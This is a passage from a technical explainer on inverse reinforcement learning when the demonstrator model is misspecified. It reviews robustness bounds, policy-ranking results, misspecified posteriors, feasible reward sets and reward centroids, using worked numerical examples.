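3. Because of the curvature, moving a distance $d$ away from $\tilde\theta$ raises the divergence by at least $cd^2/2$. So if $\theta^*$ is at distance $d$, then $cd^2/2$ is at most the model's error.

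Hong and colleagues' proof has a gap. They drop a term because they treat it as a KL divergence, which can't be negative, but the term averages over the wrong policy to be one. The argument above avoids this problem and requires only the assumed model to be log-concave. With unlimited data, even their adversarial demonstrator could therefore do little damage to a learner whose model has enough curvature.

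The bound leaves out sampling error. Hong and colleagues assume that a learner with the right model would recover the true reward from the data it has, so if the model is exactly right, the bound is zero even for a dataset of ten actions.

The bound also depends heavily on $c$. Suppose a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 chooses between two actions whose values differ by θ. If θ lies between −2 and 2, then $c$ is 0.105, and a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.44 in θ. If θ can lie between −5 and 5, then $c$ is 0.0066, and the same divergence allows an error of up to 1.7. Without any limit on θ, $c$ is zero and there is no bound.

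Log-concavity also fails whenever the learner considers rewards that differ by potential-based shaping, because the likelihood is then flat in some directions. Hong and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that exactly one reward fits best.

Their own counterexample is a 3 × 3 grid where going up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Up is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If the alternative is always worth 6, people with θ = 2 and θ = 8 both go up 88% of the time, so the likelihood has two separate peaks. Optimal Q-values contain a maximum like this whenever there are later choices, so this kind of failure is probably common.

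### Gridworlds, Lunar Lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues then tested whether realistic biases cause large errors. In three 8 × 4 gridworlds, a demonstrator could head for a distant goal with a reward of 3 or stop at a nearby cell with a reward of 1. The learner had to infer the goal's reward. Some demonstrators underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction, and others cared too little about the future. Small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward.

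They also prove that a small bias can cause only a limited divergence, but the bound can be very loose. With four actions and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 7.3 when the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9. A model would have that divergence if it gave a probability of 0.0007 to an action that the demonstrator always takes.

In Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. The results were similar for simulated pilots who misjudged the engines and for pilots who had not finished training.

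Ten people also played the game. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching a landing pad that was off to the side. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them and used it as the demonstrator. The learner's model mixed this policy with a nearly optimal one, and the reward error fell as the human policy's share rose.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because mixing in the right answer guarantees that the model ends up correct, whereas researchers who improve a model of human behaviour have no such guarantee. All of these experiments also involved inferring a single number, which allows few of the ambiguities that arise when every state has its own reward.

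### Does the learner still rank policies correctly?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a different standard. They call a model robust to a mistake if, with unlimited data, every reward the learner might settle on ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A weaker version requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies. For a learner that uses the Boltzmann model and considers every possible reward, they prove the following:

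| What the learner gets wrong | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The choice rule, if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Yes | Only if β is the sole error |
| The discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The transition probabilities | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Suppose a demonstrator is careful in one state (β = 2) and careless in another (β = 0.5). A mistake reduces reward by 1 in the first state and by 1.5 in the second. A learner that assumes β = 1 everywhere infers reductions of 2 and 0.75. It still finds the best action in each state, but if it can get only one of the two right, it chooses the first, where a mistake actually loses less reward.

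A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator has no robustness to any error, even by the weaker standard.

### Why a wrong β can be both harmless and harmful

The result for β is compatible with the previous section, where overestimating β made the learner overconfident and could lead it to the wrong trade-off between two features. The trade-off went wrong only because that learner had fixed the reward's scale, which Skalse and Abate's learner can adjust.

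Their theorem also doesn't cover how sure the learner should be with limited data. Suppose the difference in value between left and right has a standard normal prior, and the true β is 0.5 but the learner assumes 2. After seeing the demonstrator go left once, the learner is 78% sure that left is better, when it should be only 60% sure. After 55 lefts in 100 choices, it is 84% sure, when it should be 82% sure.

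The overconfidence about which action is better fades because the learner can adjust its estimate of the difference between the actions to fit the data. However, the learner will eventually underestimate the size of that difference by a factor of four. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters if the learner stops asking questions once its possible regret falls below a threshold.

### A wrong discount factor or transition model

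The forager from the first section shows why an error in the discount factor is different. Suppose her real discount factor is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.9. Walking to the tree is then worth 1.78 to her. These rewards both explain her behaviour perfectly under the learner's assumption:

| | Berries | Walk | Fruit | Home | Value of walking, γ = 0.9 | Value of walking, γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
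| True reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| Modest explanation | 1 | −0.02 | 2 | 0 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Extreme explanation | 1 | −90.02 | 102 | 100 | 1.78 | 0.76 |

Someone who plans with the extreme explanation and the forager's real discount factor will wrongly conclude that picking berries is better than walking. Any error in the discount factor can have this effect if the rewards are large enough.

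A prior usually gives some protection here. If each reward has an independent Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 5, as in the first section, the modest explanation is about $e^{570}$ times as probable as the extreme one. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

An error in the transition probabilities has a similar effect if the reward depends on where the agent lands. Suppose the action "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each move then has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. But if the agent actually always moves straight right, the first reward encourages the action and the second discourages it. This example can't arise when rewards depend only on the state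 and the action, but potential-based shaping can still cause problems, because its effect on such rewards depends on the transition probabilities.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards after removing differences that don't affect how they rank policies, such as shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If any reward is possible, even the smallest error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities means that the distance between the inferred and true rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

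They also object to Hong and colleagues' use of ordinary distance between rewards. Multiplying a reward by 10 puts it far from the original without changing any decision, while a very small reward and its negative are close together but have opposite rankings. For the same reason, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee a correct ranking after a slight change in the observed policy. With β = 2 and a difference of 0.01 between two actions, the demonstrator takes the better one 50.5% of the time. A learner would need about 20,000 observations to distinguish this preference from its opposite at odds of 50 to 1. Until then, a posterior leaves both possibilities open, unlike a single estimate. But if the demonstrator also has a slight habit of choosing the worse action, more data will eventually make the learner certain of the wrong preference.

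### Where a misspecified posterior ends up

Suppose a demonstrator goes left 70% of the time, and the learner considers only two rewards, one predicting 88% and the other 40%. Their KL divergences from the real behaviour are 0.115 and 0.184, so each action multiplies the odds for the first reward by $e^{0.069}$ on average. After 100 actions the odds are about 1,000 to 1, although both rewards make wrong predictions.

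This is an example of a general result. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under certain conditions, a misspecified posterior concentrates on the distribution with the smallest divergence from the true one, among those the prior allows. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples showing that putting some prior probability near this closest distribution is not enough to guarantee that the posterior concentrates there. The most likely reward generally converges to the same place as the posterior, so Hong and colleagues' bound also limits how far the posterior's centre ends up from the truth, if their assumptions hold.

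The posterior doesn't show when the most probable reward fits the data badly. To find that out, the learner has to compare its predictions with the data. Here it would find 70 lefts where it expected 88, a gap of more than five standard deviations. Even if the fit were good, the reward that the model implies may still differ from the person's own (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, 2025).

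The width of the posterior can be wrong even when its centre is right. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) describes conditions under which the posterior approaches a bell curve around a single best-fitting value, whether or not the model is correct. But according to the review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), the posterior variance no longer measures uncertainty correctly when the model is misspecified. For example, if a player holds each button for ten frames and the learner treats every frame as a separate decision, the learner's intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 3.2, and its 90% intervals contain the best-fitting value only 40% of the time.

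If several rewards fit equally well, the posterior can favour the one whose fit worsens most slowly as its parameters change, because more of the prior lies on parameters that fit almost as well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) studies this in a model of someone who blames either herself or her circumstances for bad outcomes. An arbitrarily small error in her model can change which explanation she comes to believe without changing which ones fit best. For example, the divergence, which measures misfit, might rise with the fourth power of the distance from one explanation and with the square of the distance from another. After 10,000 observations, parameters within about 0.1 of the first still fit well, but only those within 0.01 of the second do. If a slight error adds a squared term to the first explanation's divergence, that explanation loses its advantage.

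### Reporting every compatible reward

Some researchers avoid dependence on the prior by reporting the whole set of rewards that are compatible with the behaviour, called the feasible set, without saying which are more probable. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply this to demonstrators who all make mistakes. For each demonstrator $k$, someone declares a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how much return that person loses compared with the best policy. The learner then keeps every reward $R$ that satisfies

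$$\max_\pi V^\pi(R)-V^{\pi_k}(R)\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every demonstrator }k$$

These conditions are linear, and adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that satisfy them. The learner doesn't need the Boltzmann formula or any other model of how people make mistakes. Kim and colleagues prove that even when every demonstrator is far from optimal, the learner can identify rewards whose best policy is nearly optimal under the true reward, if the demonstrators' mistakes are varied enough.

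The experiment tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. It measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For maximum entropy IRL it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because maximum entropy IRL treats missed shortcuts as random errors and infers that people don't value them. However, the measure favours uninformative rewards, since a reward that is the same everywhere would score zero, the best possible result.

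In a second test, a language model had to use five arithmetic tools, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The reward inferred from all five demonstrators was higher for the correct answer than for a slightly wrong one 75% of the time. A constant reward would score 50%, so an uninformative reward couldn't do well on this test.

The method relies on the declared limits. For example, suppose a forager who always picks berries loses 0.8 under her true reward. A limit of 1 keeps that reward in the set, but a limit of 0.5 excludes it permanently, whereas the Boltzmann formula would only make it less probable. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits if nobody knows them.

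A learner that infers a set of rewards also needs a rule for acting on it. It can pick any reward in the set, prepare for the worst one or take an average. The first option is arbitrary and could even select a constant reward. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by the widest margin. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, argue that worst-case planning can be too cautious and hard to compute, and prefer an average.

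An average requires weights, which reintroduces something like a prior. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving all rewards between −1 and 1 equal weight, as Ramachandran and Amir suggested, favours some policies over others. Before the learner has seen the forager act, this prior gives a 62% probability that walking on is better than picking berries, because the tree offers two options and the learner expects her to take the better one. Lazzati and Metelli call this a bias, though it may be reasonable to expect more from a place with more options.

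They instead weight the rewards so that every policy the demonstrator might follow is equally represented. The average, or centroid, then has a simple formula. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, up to scale and an additive constant, it is

$$R(s,a)=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

The reward is 0 for the most common action in each state and negative for the others. The learner can estimate it from action frequencies without planning or sampling. If the demonstrator model is right, the optimal policy for this reward is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment. In a new environment, a policy optimized for this reward tends to repeat the demonstrator's actions even if they no longer achieve their purpose.

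Suppose the learner has watched the forager until it knows her policy exactly, and β = 1. The path then changes as in the section on choosing demonstrations, so that walking leads straight home. Under her true reward, that is worse than the berries by 1. The methods give different answers:

| Method | Value of walking minus value of berries |
|---|---|
| Feasible set, with every reward between −5 and 5 | Anything from −3.7 to 3.5 |
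| Posterior, with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 5 on each reward | Mean −0.08, standard deviation 2.9 |
| Centroid | 0.8 |

The set shows that behaviour alone can't determine which action is better, but it gives the learner no reason to choose either. The learner can use the posterior to choose an action, estimate expected regret and judge whether another question would be worth asking. But the posterior's 49% probability that walking is better comes partly from the prior, and more data from the old environment would never change it. The centroid is very easy to compute and gives a definite answer, but in this case the answer is wrong. The set also depends on assumptions, since its range would be infinite without the limits of −5 and 5.
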